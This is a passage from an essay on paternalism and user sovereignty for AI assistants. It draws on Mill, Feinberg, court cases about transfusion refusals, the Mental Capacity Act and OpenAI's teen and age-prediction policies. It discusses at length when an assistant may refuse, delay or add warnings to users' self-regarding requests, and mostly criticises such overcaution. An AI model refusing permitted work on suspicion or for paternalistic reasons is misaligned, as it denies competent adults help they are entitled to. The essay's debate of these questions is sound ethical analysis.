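One vaccine refusal may do very little, but a million can start an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that each refusal has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing on an infection that puts someone in hospital. A million refusals would then put about 100 people in hospital. Anyone who ignores the effect of each refusal because it is so small will ignore all 100 cases. In practice, the chance also rises as more people refuse, because a disease spreads more easily when fewer people are immune.

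Still, on these figures, each person's share stays at one in 10,000 whether she is the only person to refuse or one of a million. Adding effects together can also rule out choices that people are entitled to make. Hospitals would close if every nurse resigned, yet each nurse may resign. But the cases differ, because nurses who resign stop doing work they have no permanent duty to do, whereas people who refuse the vaccine expose others to a disease.

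Total effects matter more to the company that runs an assistant, because its choices reach millions of people. It has good reason to have the assistant explain the risk to others when someone asks about refusing a vaccine, but no reason to treat one woman's question as if she were about to put 100 people in hospital.

### When other people consent

Consent can bring a decision back inside the user's domain. If the brother reads the chapter about his addiction and agrees to it, his privacy is no longer a reason against publishing. Mill limited this to adults of ordinary understanding, and the brother cannot consent for his ex-wife, who appears in the same chapter. The assistant will usually have only the writer's word that the brother agreed.

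Other people's consent matters only when the decision affects them in a way that counts. An employer does not have to consent to an employee's resignation, or a mother to her adult child's tattoo. Mill also treated conduct as a person's own if it "needs not affect them unless they like". By that test, the tattoo is still self-regarding when a stranger on a bus can see it, because the stranger can look out of the window instead.

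### Splitting a mixed case

A mixed case is a decision that is largely the user's own but also affects people who have not consented, such as a user's decision to write a memoir that mentions her brother on one page. The assistant would ignore her brother if it treated the whole decision as hers, but treating none of it as hers would give the assistant a say over the entire memoir because of that one page.

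It usually helps for an assistant to separate the choices in a request. A memoirist, for example, decides whether to write, what to reveal about herself, and what to reveal about her brother. The first two decisions are hers, so the assistant should help her describe her breakdown frankly even if it thinks she will regret being so open. The pages about her brother raise questions of accuracy and privacy, so the assistant might suggest changing his name or asking him to read a draft, and it might decline to include his medical history.

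Concern for third parties should not become an excuse for paternalism. When an assistant considers the brother's privacy, it might also treat the damage the book could do to the writer's own career as a reason to refuse. It can tell her about that risk, but on Feinberg's view only the effect on her brother can count as a reason to withhold help.

The other cases also combine a self-regarding decision with something that affects other people. A nurse may decide to leave her job, but walking out halfway through a night shift endangers patients, so the assistant can help her write the resignation letter and object to the timing. It can help the man who wants a vasectomy arrange it, but not help him convince his wife that they are still trying for a baby. It can give someone who refuses a vaccine accurate information about exemptions, but it should not forge a certificate that other people will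 rely on.

Some decisions cannot be divided into a part that concerns only the user and a part that concerns others. For example, a woman writing about a childhood spent looking after her alcoholic mother has to describe her mother's drinking. Even Feinberg would allow weighing their claims against each other here, because the mother has a claim over what others learn about her. The daughter's claim is strong, since this was her childhood. The assistant can help her write about the nights she put her mother to bed, and suggest that she show her mother the chapter before it is published. If she would rather not, the chapter is still hers to write. However, the assistant can reasonably decline to quote the letters her mother sent from the clinic until her mother agrees.

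## Risks taken by parents and carers

Suppose the woman planning the solo winter climb has two children, aged four and seven, but her request is otherwise the same. She would still be risking her own body in her own free time, but if she died, her children would lose their mother. That loss would affect them directly, whatever they think of mountaineering, and they are too young to consent to the risk. The climb becomes a mixed case under the test that Feinberg takes from Mill.

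### A duty to somebody in particular

Mill's exception for decisions that break a definite duty applies to "assignable" obligations, meaning those owed to a person we can name. Children are the clearest example, and Mill held that parents take on obligations to them by bringing them into existence.

Mill's drunken policeman has made himself unable to do his duty, and his drinking matters only because it caused that failure. Likewise, if the climber leaves her children alone in the flat for a weekend, she wrongs them whether she spends it on a mountain or at a conference. The danger of the climb itself is harder to classify, because the policeman is already unfit for duty, while the climber will probably come home. Mill didn't say how large a risk of damage has to be before it counts.

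Someone who says that a mother shouldn't make this climb may mean that she wrongs her children by going, that others are entitled to stop her, or that nobody should help her. Each claim needs its own argument. Mill thought that public opinion, not the law, should punish people who merely lack consideration for others. But he allowed the state to force a man who was failing to support his children to do so, if necessary by making him work. The climber has not yet failed her children and may never do so.

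### Parents who refused blood

Most American court cases about whether others may stop a parent from taking a risk have involved Jehovah's Witnesses, whose religion has long taught that the Bible forbids blood transfusions. In September 1963 Jessie Jones, the 25-year-old mother of a seven-month-old child, lost two thirds of her blood from a ruptured ulcer. She and her husband refused a transfusion, and a district judge turned down the hospital's request to give her one anyway. The hospital's lawyers then went to an appeal judge, J. Skelly Wright, who visited her bedside and signed an order allowing the transfusion 80 minutes after they approached him.

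In *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc.*, Judge Wright (1964) reasoned that because the state does not let a parent abandon a child, it should not allow a mother's refusal of a potentially life-saving blood transfusion, "this most ultimate of voluntary abandonments". He added that she had a responsibility to the community to care for her infant. But he also relied on her being too ill to decide, her wish to live and the lack of time, and he said he was not settling the merits of the dispute.

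The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc* (1964). Three judges wanted Wright's orders removed from the record so that nobody could cite them as precedent. One of them, Warren Burger, argued that the right to be let alone also protects foolish and unreasonable choices, including refusing treatment at great risk.

Eight years later, another Washington court considered the case of Charles Osborne, a 34-year-old father of two who was bleeding internally after a tree fell on him. The judges sent a colleague to his bedside, where he told her, "I wish to live, but with no blood transfusions." His wife said she would take over his business and his brothers would keep it running. She also said the family had savings, and relatives were ready to care for the children. Judge Nebeker (1972), in *In Re Osborne*, upheld the refusal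 because Osborne had chosen knowingly and provided for his children. Osborne survived without the transfusion.

Denise Nicoleau, a 36-year-old nurse, began to haemorrhage after a Caesarean delivery in New York in 1988. A judge authorised transfusions without notifying her or her husband, although there was time to do so. A first appeal court cancelled the order, partly because the father and other relatives could look after the baby. The hospital appealed again, arguing that a child is always better off with two parents.

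New York's highest court ruled for Nicoleau in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (1990) without relying on the father's availability to care for the child. Chief Judge Wachtler found nothing in common law or statute that made a patient's right to refuse treatment depend on having no children. He added that New York allows parents to do dangerous things even though their children might be orphaned, and that he knew of no state law requiring parents to take extra precautions. Two judges, Simons and Hancock, agreed with the outcome but thought the majority had made the right practically absolute. Both would have let courts consider a child's need for a young, healthy mother whom a routine transfusion would almost certainly save.

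Later state rulings have mostly favoured parents too. In Massachusetts, Chief Justice Liacos (1991) held in *Norwood Hospital v. Munoz* that a competent parent's refusal stands unless compelling evidence shows that the child will be abandoned. In *Matter of Dubreuil*, Chief Justice Barkett (1993) wrote for Florida's supreme court that the state must prove abandonment and that courts should presume a surviving parent will take over. She gave the Georgetown decision little weight, but allowed that a future case might justify overriding a parent. *Patient privacy and autonomy* describes a 1996 ruling in which Connecticut's supreme court held that a hospital had violated a new mother's right of self-determination by giving her blood. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) reports that the Witnesses' governing body announced a major change to its position in September 2026, which may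 make such disputes rarer.

These decisions protect people from unwanted medical treatment, so they apply only partly to the climb. A state could close a mountain without forcing treatment on anyone. Still, the patients ran far greater risks than most climbers do. Yolanda Munoz's doctor thought she had an even chance of bleeding again, and that if she did, she would probably die without a transfusion.

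### Whether someone else can take over

Other people can do much of what a parent owes a child. Grandparents and nurseries provide meals and supervision every working day, and nobody thinks parents who use them have broken a duty. But if a four-year-old's mother dies, no care arrangement can replace her.

The Munoz family's circumstances show how much a co-parent and insurance can cover if a parent dies. Yolanda Munoz was the main carer for her five-year-old son and earned about $5,200 a year. Her husband earned about $93,600 as a truck driver, working sixteen hours a day on weekdays. His sister and brother-in-law were willing to help. If Yolanda had died, he would have received $50,000 in life insurance, roughly what the couple still owed on the truck.

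The trial judge thought her death would leave the boy emotionally abandoned. Liacos replied that every child who loses a mother suffers, but that this was not enough to override her refusal when the father and other relatives were willing to care for him. He quoted a Florida court, which had said that the law cannot "measure increments of love". The father's income and the policy covered the boy's material needs, but money could not replace most of what his mother did for him.

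A co-parent's agreement to the risk offers more reassurance than insurance, because it shows that someone will be there to care for the children. It also means that he cannot complain about the risk on his own behalf. But he cannot waive the children's claims. Kant held that children have a right to their parents' care until they can look after themselves, and on that view each parent owes the children a duty that the other cannot waive.

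So if a willing father is at home, the state has little reason to stop the climber, because a court only has to establish that her children will have adequate care. She may still owe it to them to choose a safer mountain.

### A one-in-500 risk of death

Suppose the climb carries a one-in-500 risk of death. Suppose also that, apart from the climb, the climber and the children's father each have a 3% chance of dying before the younger child turns eighteen in fourteen years, and that these two risks are independent. These figures are invented, but they can be used to compare one climb, a climb every winter and a much more dangerous route.

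| What she does | Chance that the children lose her | Chance that they lose both parents |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 3.0% | 0.09% |
| Makes the climb once | 3.2% | 0.10% |
| Makes it every winter for fourteen years | 5.7% | 0.17% |
| Makes one climb with a one-in-ten risk | 12.7% | 0.38% |

One climb adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the children lose their mother. Repeating it every winter nearly doubles that chance, so she should consider how often she climbs as well as whether to make this trip. A father at home makes the children much less likely to be left without a parent, but no less likely to lose her. If she is raising them alone, the middle column also gives the chance that they will be left without a parent.

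There is no exact level of risk above which a parent wrongs her children. The limit can't be zero, or a parent could not drive to a friend's wedding. Barkett observed that society does not condemn someone who dies performing an act of bravery just because she had children. The comparison is weaker for the climber because she isn't rescuing anyone, but parents may also do things for their own sake. If she takes a one-in-500 risk and the children have a capable father at home, it is hard to say that she wrongs them. She probably does wrong them if she is their only parent, has arranged no care for them and chooses the one-in-ten route.

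### Helping a parent who is going anyway

An assistant that refuses, for the children's sake, to plan the climb is not being paternalistic, because it is not acting for the climber's own good. Groll's objection to refusals therefore does not apply, provided the children are the real reason. But if she will go anyway, refusing does not help them. Their need for her to come home is a good reason to give her an accurate schedule and a firm turn-back time.

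The man at Mill's unsafe bridge risks only himself, so that example does not settle what to do when children would also be harmed. The assistant can reasonably ask the climber who will look after her children while she is away, and whether that person has her route and knows when to call for help. It can also suggest that she check her life insurance and name a guardian in her will. Once she has considered these points, the assistant should write the plan.

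The assistant should decline tasks that would wrong the children or prevent someone from protecting them. If the parent intends to leave them alone, it can help her find childcare but should not plan a weekend that leaves them unsupervised. If she wants a cover story for their father, it should not write one, because he cannot prepare to take over their care if he thinks she is at a conference.

### Mothers and unpaid carers

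Limiting people's risks for the sake of their dependants tends to restrict those who do most of the caring. If the test is how badly others would manage without someone, a father who has left the childcare to his wife is freer to go climbing than she is. In her survey of earlier cases, Barkett describes a divorced Florida father who refused a blood transfusion. The courts upheld his refusal, and one consideration in his favour was that his daughter lived in another state and he seldom saw her.

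Barkett identified two appellate-era decisions that found abandonment, and both concerned mothers. Men have also received transfusions against their wishes, as in *United States v. George* (1965), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, and a handful of cases is too few to show how courts treat each sex overall. Winning on appeal did little for Nicoleau because doctors had already given her the blood. The same thing happened to Patricia Dubreuil, who was separated from her husband and had four children.

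The lower courts in Dubreuil's case assumed that nobody would care for the children if she died, without finding out whether their father would. Barkett warned that this assumption could reinforce the stereotype of mothers as carers and fathers as irresponsible. In a dissent, Justice McDonald wrote, "Mothers do not abandon the nest," and argued that young children's need for their mother outweighed her religious freedom.

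Pregnant women face a related burden. Yurkanin and Maney (2026), in *They Didn't Want to Have C-Sections*, report that two Florida women had to attend court hearings by video while in labour to contest Caesarean sections. A judge ordered one of them to have the operation. These disputes raise a further question because they were about a fetus, not children who already had another parent to care for them, but no father can face such an order.

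The best reply is that children do depend on their parents, and ignoring this would shift the burden from their mother to them. That is a good reason to take their dependence into account, but not to give less freedom to the parent who does more of the caring. Barkett's presumption that the other parent will take over helps because it treats an absent father's duty as equal to the mother's. An assistant can do the same by asking a father who plans the climb the same questions about childcare as it would ask a mother, and by not treating a mother's mention of her children as a reason for suspicion.

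Unpaid carers for adults have a stronger claim than parents to decide which risks they take. Dubreuil argued that if courts could force treatment on parents, they might eventually force it on a woman who looks after her elderly father. Barkett thought the argument had some merit. The daughter did not bring her father into existence, and she may usually stop caring for him if she gives others time to take over. If she may stop altogether, a one-in-500 risk that a climb will force her to stop hardly removes her right to decide whether to go. She does owe him a replacement carer for the weekend, and the assistant can help her find one.

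## When a person is competent to decide

The courts that let parents refuse blood transfusions for themselves accepted that they were competent to decide, but Jessie Jones may not have been. Judge Wright thought she was too ill to decide, and if he was right, even a firm believer in personal sovereignty could have approved her transfusion regardless of whether she had a child.

Every theory of sovereignty needs a competence threshold. Without one, Feinberg would have to give a toddler who wanted to play on a railway line the same final say as an adult who wanted to go climbing. Ripstein gives each person charge of her own means, so he has to say who looks after those means while she cannot set purposes for herself. Dwyer (2025), in *Clarifying Parens Patriae*, points out that legal systems treat a third of humanity, including children and adults with conditions such as dementia, as unable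 to govern their own lives.

The threshold can also let paternalism back in. A doctor who may not overrule a competent patient can declare her incompetent instead. If he treats her refusal of good advice as a sign of confusion, she keeps the right to decide only while she agrees with him. An assistant could likewise take the solo climber's decision to go up alone in January as proof that she isn't thinking clearly.

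Someone who falls below the threshold still has claims on whoever decides for her. Dwyer argues that when a state takes over a choice that an autonomous adult would make for herself, it should act as a loyal trustee and serve only the person it is deciding for. By the same standard, a company that treats a user as unfit to decide should not base the decision on its own interests.

### Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice

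In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg describes a perfectly voluntary choice. The person choosing is competent, which rules out infants and people with the most severe mental illnesses. Nobody coerces him or manipulates him by subtler means, such as hypnotic suggestion. He isn't ignorant or mistaken about his circumstances or the likely results. Nothing temporarily distorts his judgement, such as exhaustion, agitation, a powerful passion, drugs, pain or a rushed deadline.

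Hardly any real choice meets all these conditions. People take jobs when they are tired and get married when they are in love. Feinberg therefore asks only whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he requires it to be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse. A user who has been awake since five can order a sofa without anyone worrying about her state of mind, but if she wants to get a face tattoo that evening, her tiredness is a reason to ask whether she has thought about it before today.

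Questions about a person's competence should separate mistakes of fact from differences in values, as Feinberg does in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). His example is a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If the patient insists the drug is harmless, Feinberg sides with the doctor. If the patient says he wants to be harmed, others have good reason to check whether he is in his right mind. But if he says the pleasure is worth the harm, the decision is his.

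The climber's request is most like the patient's last answer. But the condition about ignorance needs care, because everyone who plans a climb is ignorant of something. If any gap in her knowledge made her choice involuntary, an assistant could always find a reason to refuse. Usually it can tell her what she doesn't know, and her ignorance is then no longer a reason to refuse.

### Fixed and risk-relative thresholds

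Someone still has to decide whether a patient's refusal stands. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock treat competence as a yes-or-no finding about one decision at one time. To be competent, in their account, a person must be able to understand and communicate, be able to reason about the options, and have a reasonably stable set of values.

Buchanan and Brock then consider how much of these abilities a person needs. Some people will come to harm through choices they were in no state to make if the standard is too low, and others will lose decisions they could have made perfectly well if it is too high. Setting the standard too low is worse when the choice is more dangerous, so they raise it as the expected harm of a choice increases compared with the alternatives. Defenders of a fixed threshold think the standard should stay the same whatever the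 person chooses.

Suppose doctors offer a feverish man with appendicitis an operation that will almost certainly save him, and he will probably die without it. Suppose they could also score his ability to decide, and he scores 50 out of 100.

| Standard | Score needed to accept | Score needed to refuse | What he may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 40 | 40 | He may accept or refuse |
| Fixed, high | 60 | 60 | Neither; someone else decides |
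| Risk-relative | 20 | 80 | He may accept but not refuse |

The bottom row shows the best-known objection to the risk-relative standard, which Mark Wicclair made in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991). The man is answering the same question with the same mental abilities whether he says yes or no. If doctors will not accept his refusal, his consent seems to count only because they agree with it, and asking him was a formality.

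Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry. In their view, a finding of competence settles who should decide, and who should decide depends partly on the consequences of the person's choice. A driver may be fit for a quiet road but not for a motorway in snow, because driving in snow takes more skill. Refusing an operation, however, needn't take more thought than accepting it. A closer comparison is a novice tightrope walker, whom we might allow to walk above a net but not above concrete, though the walk takes the same skill. If we stop her from walking above concrete even though she knows exactly how good she is, we are protecting her from a risk she has chosen.

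The risk-relative standard therefore suits people who already weigh sovereignty against safety, as Buchanan and Brock openly do. It is more awkward for Feinberg, who says that danger to a person can never outweigh her sovereignty, yet whose account lets the same danger raise the standard of voluntariness until her choice no longer meets it. This makes it hard to dismiss Pope's complaint that Feinberg stretches soft paternalism.

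Tom Beauchamp and James Childress address this problem in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by keeping the required ability fixed and varying how much evidence of it is needed. If the man accepts the operation, a short conversation is enough. If he refuses, his doctors should spend longer with him and perhaps ask a colleague for a second opinion, but if he passes the same test, his refusal stands. Some asymmetry remains, since a doctor who is still unsure will probably act on a yes and hesitate over a no. But the patient can resolve a doubt by answering questions, whereas he couldn't raise his ability to meet a higher standard. An assistant that respects sovereignty should likewise question the climber more carefully than it would a hill walker, but require the same ability of both.

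### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

Parliament wrote a mostly fixed test into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers people aged sixteen and over in England and Wales. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to it;
- retain that information, even if only for a short time;
- use or weigh the information in making the decision;
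- communicate the decision by any means.

A person lacks capacity only if they cannot make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Someone who is merely rash still has capacity.

The Act also puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts her capacity. Others must assume she has capacity unless the evidence shows that she probably lacks it, and they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. They may not conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise, or merely because of her age, appearance or diagnosis.

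The test for competence doesn't become stricter when a person chooses the more dangerous option. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, so a man with appendicitis has to understand that he may die without the operation, whether he accepts or refuses it. A grave decision may require understanding more, but the requirement is the same whichever option he chooses.

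The requirement to weigh information leaves the most room for paternalism, because an assessor who can't imagine making a choice may conclude that nobody could have weighed it properly. That conclusion is sometimes right. In 2012 Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that a woman with severe anorexia, known as E, could not weigh the benefits of eating because her fear of gaining weight overwhelmed everything else. An assessor has to ask how a person reached her decision, because that is what distinguishes E from a woman who gives an unusual answer after careful thought.

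The climber passes this test, judging by what she has said. She has asked for a turn-back time, which suggests that she understands the danger, and nothing points to an impairment. Her plan may be unwise, but under the Act that alone does not show that she is unable to decide.

### Minors

English law bases competence partly on age and partly on understanding. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords ruled by three to two that a doctor may sometimes give contraceptive treatment to a girl under sixteen without her parents' agreement. Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide ends when a child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed".

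Competence in this sense comes in degrees. A thirteen-year-old may understand what it means to have a broken wrist set long before she understands what a sterilisation would mean, so doctors have to judge each child's competence separately for each decision.

Judges have not given young people's refusals the same force. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes, although by statute her consent would have been as effective as an adult's. This resembles the asymmetry that critics find absurd in Buchanan and Brock, but it has a different basis. The judges held that a court can overrule even a competent minor, so they did not have to pretend that she understood less when she refused treatment than when she consented to it.

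Delay works well for some of a young person's choices. A fifteen-year-old who wants a tattoo loses little by waiting until she is eighteen. But waiting three years for contraception, or for advice about a violent boyfriend, may harm her more than a poor decision would. Adults usually have to wait only hours or days, but a child can have to wait for most of her adolescence.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. The company commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, treating teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and making its expectations clear. It wants its models to take extra care with subjects including self-harm, sexual roleplay, eating disorders and dangerous activities.

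A solo winter climb is dangerous, so a seventeen-year-old who asked for the climber's plan should get a more protective answer. This is a reasonable starting point, though a seventeen-year-old raised in a mountain rescue family may know far more about avalanches than a thirty-year-old beginner. Under *Gillick*, an adult would find out what she understands. An assistant that is more protective of teenagers could also do some of this by talking through the avalanche forecast with her and suggesting that she take the plan to a club instructor.

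Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object to rules that rely only on group membership. They want chatbots that offer emotional support to respond to signs of vulnerability in the conversation, because how well a person is coping can change over time. They make a partial exception for minors, because some risks to a child never show in what the child writes. With adults, their approach creates a risk that an assistant will mistake vulnerability for incompetence and take decisions away from distressed people who can still make them. A grieving widow, for example, is vulnerable in their sense but usually still competent to sell her car.

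### Predicting a user's age

These rules depend on knowing who is under 18, and children can lie about their age. OpenAI first applied its protections to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it was introducing a model to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, partly so that the company could "treat adults like adults". If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it gives them the teenage version.

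Since August 2026 that version has been a product called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI is applying it to every user under eighteen it can detect, and that the product excludes romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an adult's account may move to the teenage version after months of ordinary use. She then receives an email and a prompt to verify her age, and the restrictions end if she proves that she is an adult.

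The December 2025 announcement of this default included no error rates, so it is hard to say how many adults it affects. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system identifies 90 of them as minors but also misidentifies 5% of the 900 adults. It would then place 135 people in the teenage version, of whom 45, or a third, would be adults, and ten minors would keep the adult version. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, so that it caught 98 of the minors but also 15% of the adults, only two minors would keep the adult version, but 135 of the 233 people in the teenage version, more than half, would be adults.

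This default reverses the presumption in the Mental Capacity Act, because the adult has to prove that she may decide for herself. The burden is fairly light if she can verify her age in a few minutes, but heavier if verification isn't available for her account or if she would rather not give proof of her age to Persona, the outside company that checks it.

Identifying a minor correctly also achieves little if the protections then fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under eighteen, based on more than 4,000 prompts tried before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, the parents received no alerts.

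### Intoxication

Drink and drugs can impair someone's judgement as badly as an illness, but the effect usually wears off by morning. If a drunk user wants to send his boss a resignation letter late on a Saturday night, the assistant can write the draft and suggest that he reread it in the morning before sending it. He loses nothing by waiting, since his boss won't read it overnight. Because a delay is enough here, the assistant doesn't have to work out exactly how drunk he is.

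An assistant would be wrong to delay everything a drunk man asks for. If he wants a taxi home, or asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller after six pints, he needs the answer now. Many people also choose intoxication in advance because they want its effects. If a woman decides while sober to spend her birthday drinking and singing karaoke, an assistant that offers to postpone the karaoke until she has a clear head has misunderstood her plan, because singing while drunk was part of it.

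She may also have made other plans while sober. If she told the assistant at six o'clock not to help her message her former husband that night, the assistant has more reason to treat that instruction as her decision than the request she types at midnight, just as Odysseus's crew had more reason to follow his earlier orders than his pleas to be untied.

### Mania and delusion

Mania is harder to wait out. It can last for weeks, and the person may feel better than ever and see no reason to seek help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep and feels wonderful and close to "universal truths". The user asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland the next day, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots".

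In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant acknowledges the user's energy, points out the lack of sleep and that the decision may be impulsive, and suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone close, without listing any flights. In the reply OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant celebrates the user's mood and immediately lists flights.

Feinberg would find several reasons for doubt here, including exhaustion, excitement and possible illness, and the violating reply makes things worse by feeding the excitement. But the user asked only for a search, and seeing a list of prices doesn't commit anyone to buying. The assistant could have given the prices, said plainly that two nights without sleep and a sudden sense of cosmic insight can be signs of mania, and urged the user to sleep before paying. That reply would still be risky, because someone in a manic state might buy the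 ticket within a minute. Withholding the list restricts the user only slightly and briefly, and there is a respectable case for it. The approved reply should at least have said that the assistant had not searched and what would change its answer.

If the assistant could book the trip with the user's card, however, it should wait, because the fare might not be refundable and a person in a manic episode could end up alone in a foreign country. If the user were a student who had been up finishing an essay, a night's sleep might settle the question. If the user wrote again after a third sleepless night, more excited than before, another day's delay would do little good, and the assistant should press the user harder to involve a friend or a doctor.

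The example comes from the October 2025 edition. In that edition, OpenAI also tells its models to raise a concern briefly and then respect the user's decision once she understands it, which suggests that a rested user who repeated the request should get her flights. Under the October 2026 edition, according to Mowshowitz, a model should check with a user who may have second thoughts and, where needed, seek clarification or offer safer alternatives. For the flight to Iceland, that would favour asking about sleep, or offering to look at fares for the following week, over ignoring the request.

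The new edition also has a section on context. Newsroom America reports that it covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to infer what someone wants. This could help a user with bipolar disorder who, while well, asked the assistant to warn her if she stops sleeping. It could also harm her if a stored diagnosis led the assistant to treat every large purchase as a symptom. Xu and colleagues propose that an assessment should lapse when the situation that prompted it ends, and English law forbids inferring incapacity merely from a diagnosis.

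A person can have delusions and still be competent. In *Re C* (1993), C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon thought C would probably die without an amputation below the knee, but C refused it. He believed, falsely, that he had had a great international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. Mr Justice Thorpe found that C nevertheless understood what the doctors had told him about his leg and had made a clear choice. He barred the hospital from amputating without C's consent, and C survived the infection without losing his leg.

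A person's competence to make a decision depends on whether a delusion is driving it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user thinks that television newscasters can read his thoughts. If he isn't distressed, the assistant in the approved reply asks whether they have ever said something unrelated to what he was thinking. If he is distressed and asks why they might be targeting him, the assistant declines to suggest reasons and encourages him to talk to a clinician or someone he trusts. If the same man asked for a lasagne recipe or help with his tax return, his belief about the newscasters would be no reason to refuse. But if he wanted to sell his flat so that they could no longer find him, his decision would depend on the delusion, and waiting a day would not help because he would probably still believe it tomorrow. The assistant should decline to draft the listing, tell him why, and encourage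 him to talk to someone who can see him in person.

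## Deciding from the user's description alone

The judges who ruled on C's gangrene and E's anorexia heard evidence from doctors. An assistant usually has only the user's account and cannot check it. The climber may have two children she did not mention, or may be taking a friend who thinks the route is easy. Other users misstate their age, or give only their side of a quarrel with a partner.

Some of these accounts are lies, but many leave facts out with no intent to deceive. The climber may have said nothing about her children because she was only asking for a kit list.

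### Presuming that the decision is the user's own

Almost any request could be part of a plan to harm someone else. A man who asks for a mushroom recipe might intend to poison his aunt. If the mere possibility of harm to others stopped a request from being self-regarding, an assistant could almost never treat a decision as the user's own. It should therefore presume that a request is self-regarding whenever the user's description, taken as true, makes it so.

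Specific evidence can defeat this presumption. The climber might describe a solo trip and then ask what "the two of us" should pack, or a man might ask how to open his own front door and then ask when the owners usually get home. The fact that burglars exist doesn't count as specific evidence, because it applies equally to every user. The presumption can also fail when the possible harm to others is grave. If a false description could get somebody killed, an assistant may need more than the user's word, even if nothing in the message sounds false.

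The Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity works similarly. But a mistake about who is affected harms someone who took no part in the conversation, whereas a mistake about capacity mostly harms the person herself.

### A rule with three quantities

Suppose a man says he has locked himself out of his house and asks how to open the door without a key. If he is telling the truth, he will use the answer only on his own property, but if he is lying, he may be a burglar. Under a simple rule, the assistant should help when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, where p is the probability that he is telling the truth, B is the benefit of helping if he is, and H is the harm of helping if he is not.

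- p is the probability that the description is true in the respects that matter. Since an assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, p is roughly the share of those people who are telling the truth.
- B is the benefit of the help to a truthful user, compared with what he could easily get elsewhere.
- H is the harm to other people if the description is false, compared with what would have happened anyway. It is small if the burglar could learn the same thing from a video.

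Suppose that p is 0.98 and B is 1. Opening the wrong house might do 20 units of harm. Someone else, just as likely to be truthful, says he has forgotten the code to his gun safe. If he is really a teenager trying to get his father's guns, the harm might be 100.

| | House door | Gun safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the description is false (H) | 20 | 100 |
| Expected benefit, pB | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Expected harm, (1 − p)H | 0.40 | 2.00 |
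| Verdict | Help | Do not help |
| Value of p above which the rule favours helping | 95.2% | 99.0% |

With p at 0.98, the verdict changes when H reaches 49. The verdict also depends on small differences in p that nobody can measure. If 99.5% of the people asking about gun safes were truthful, the expected harm would fall to 0.5 and the assistant should help. An assistant rarely finds out which users lied, so experience does little to correct its estimate of p.

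B can also make the rule paternalistic. An assistant that thinks the solo climb is bad for the climber might give B a negative value. Under the rule, it would then have to refuse even if it were certain that her whole message was true and nobody else was in danger.

### The truthful user's complaint

If the assistant turns away everyone who asks about a gun safe, 98 of every 100 people it turns away are telling the truth. The rule accounts for what each of them loses by having a locked safe, but not for the assistant disregarding their word about their own property because of what other people might do.

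On a sovereignty view, that is a separate complaint, and its strength does not depend on how much benefit the man loses. He could make it even if a locksmith arrived five minutes later and he lost nothing from the refusal, just as Ripstein's homeowner can complain about a nap that did no damage.

The complaint has limits, because declining to rely on a stranger's word is different from calling him a liar. Few people feel insulted when a bank asks for their password. But the password gives customers a way to prove who they are, and an assistant often has no equivalent. It can at least give its reason accurately, by saying "I can't tell whose safe this is," which is true whoever is asking, rather than "I can't help with a burglary," which accuses the user.

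### How each position would amend the rule

People who treat sovereignty as one interest among others can add a term, W, for the wrong of disbelieving a truthful adult. The assistant then helps when p(B + W) is greater than (1 − p)H. In the gun safe case, it would help only if W exceeded about 1.04, which means that being disbelieved would have to be slightly worse for the man than going without the help. People who weigh sovereignty this way would also count harm to the user herself. If the climber has exaggerated her experience, her own death counts toward H, so the assistant will refuse more often.

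Feinberg would leave that harm out. A climber who exaggerates her experience to the assistant still knows what she is risking. He would also not let the assistant lower B because it thinks her plan foolish. His reasoning about danger to other people, though, resembles the rule. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of his work on criminal law, he held that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify a ban. He could therefore accept a refusal over the gun safe, since the possible victims are sovereign too. But he could not accept treating the truthful owner's authority as merely the benefit of having the safe open.

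A Kantian would instead start by presuming innocence. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant makes being "beyond reproach" part of everyone's original right, so others must treat a person as having done no wrong until she does something that affects their rights. Anyone who doubts the man's word therefore needs evidence about him in particular. If he lied, the burglary is his own doing, and an assistant that helped in good faith did not choose it.

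That does little to help the owner of the house, but a Kantian can also accept a general rule that restricts one kind of help for everybody, such as requiring proof of ownership before helping anyone with a gun safe. A pharmacist who asks every customer for a prescription isn't accusing any of them. Likewise, a company that adopts such a rule wrongs nobody unless it has promised the help.

### Asking

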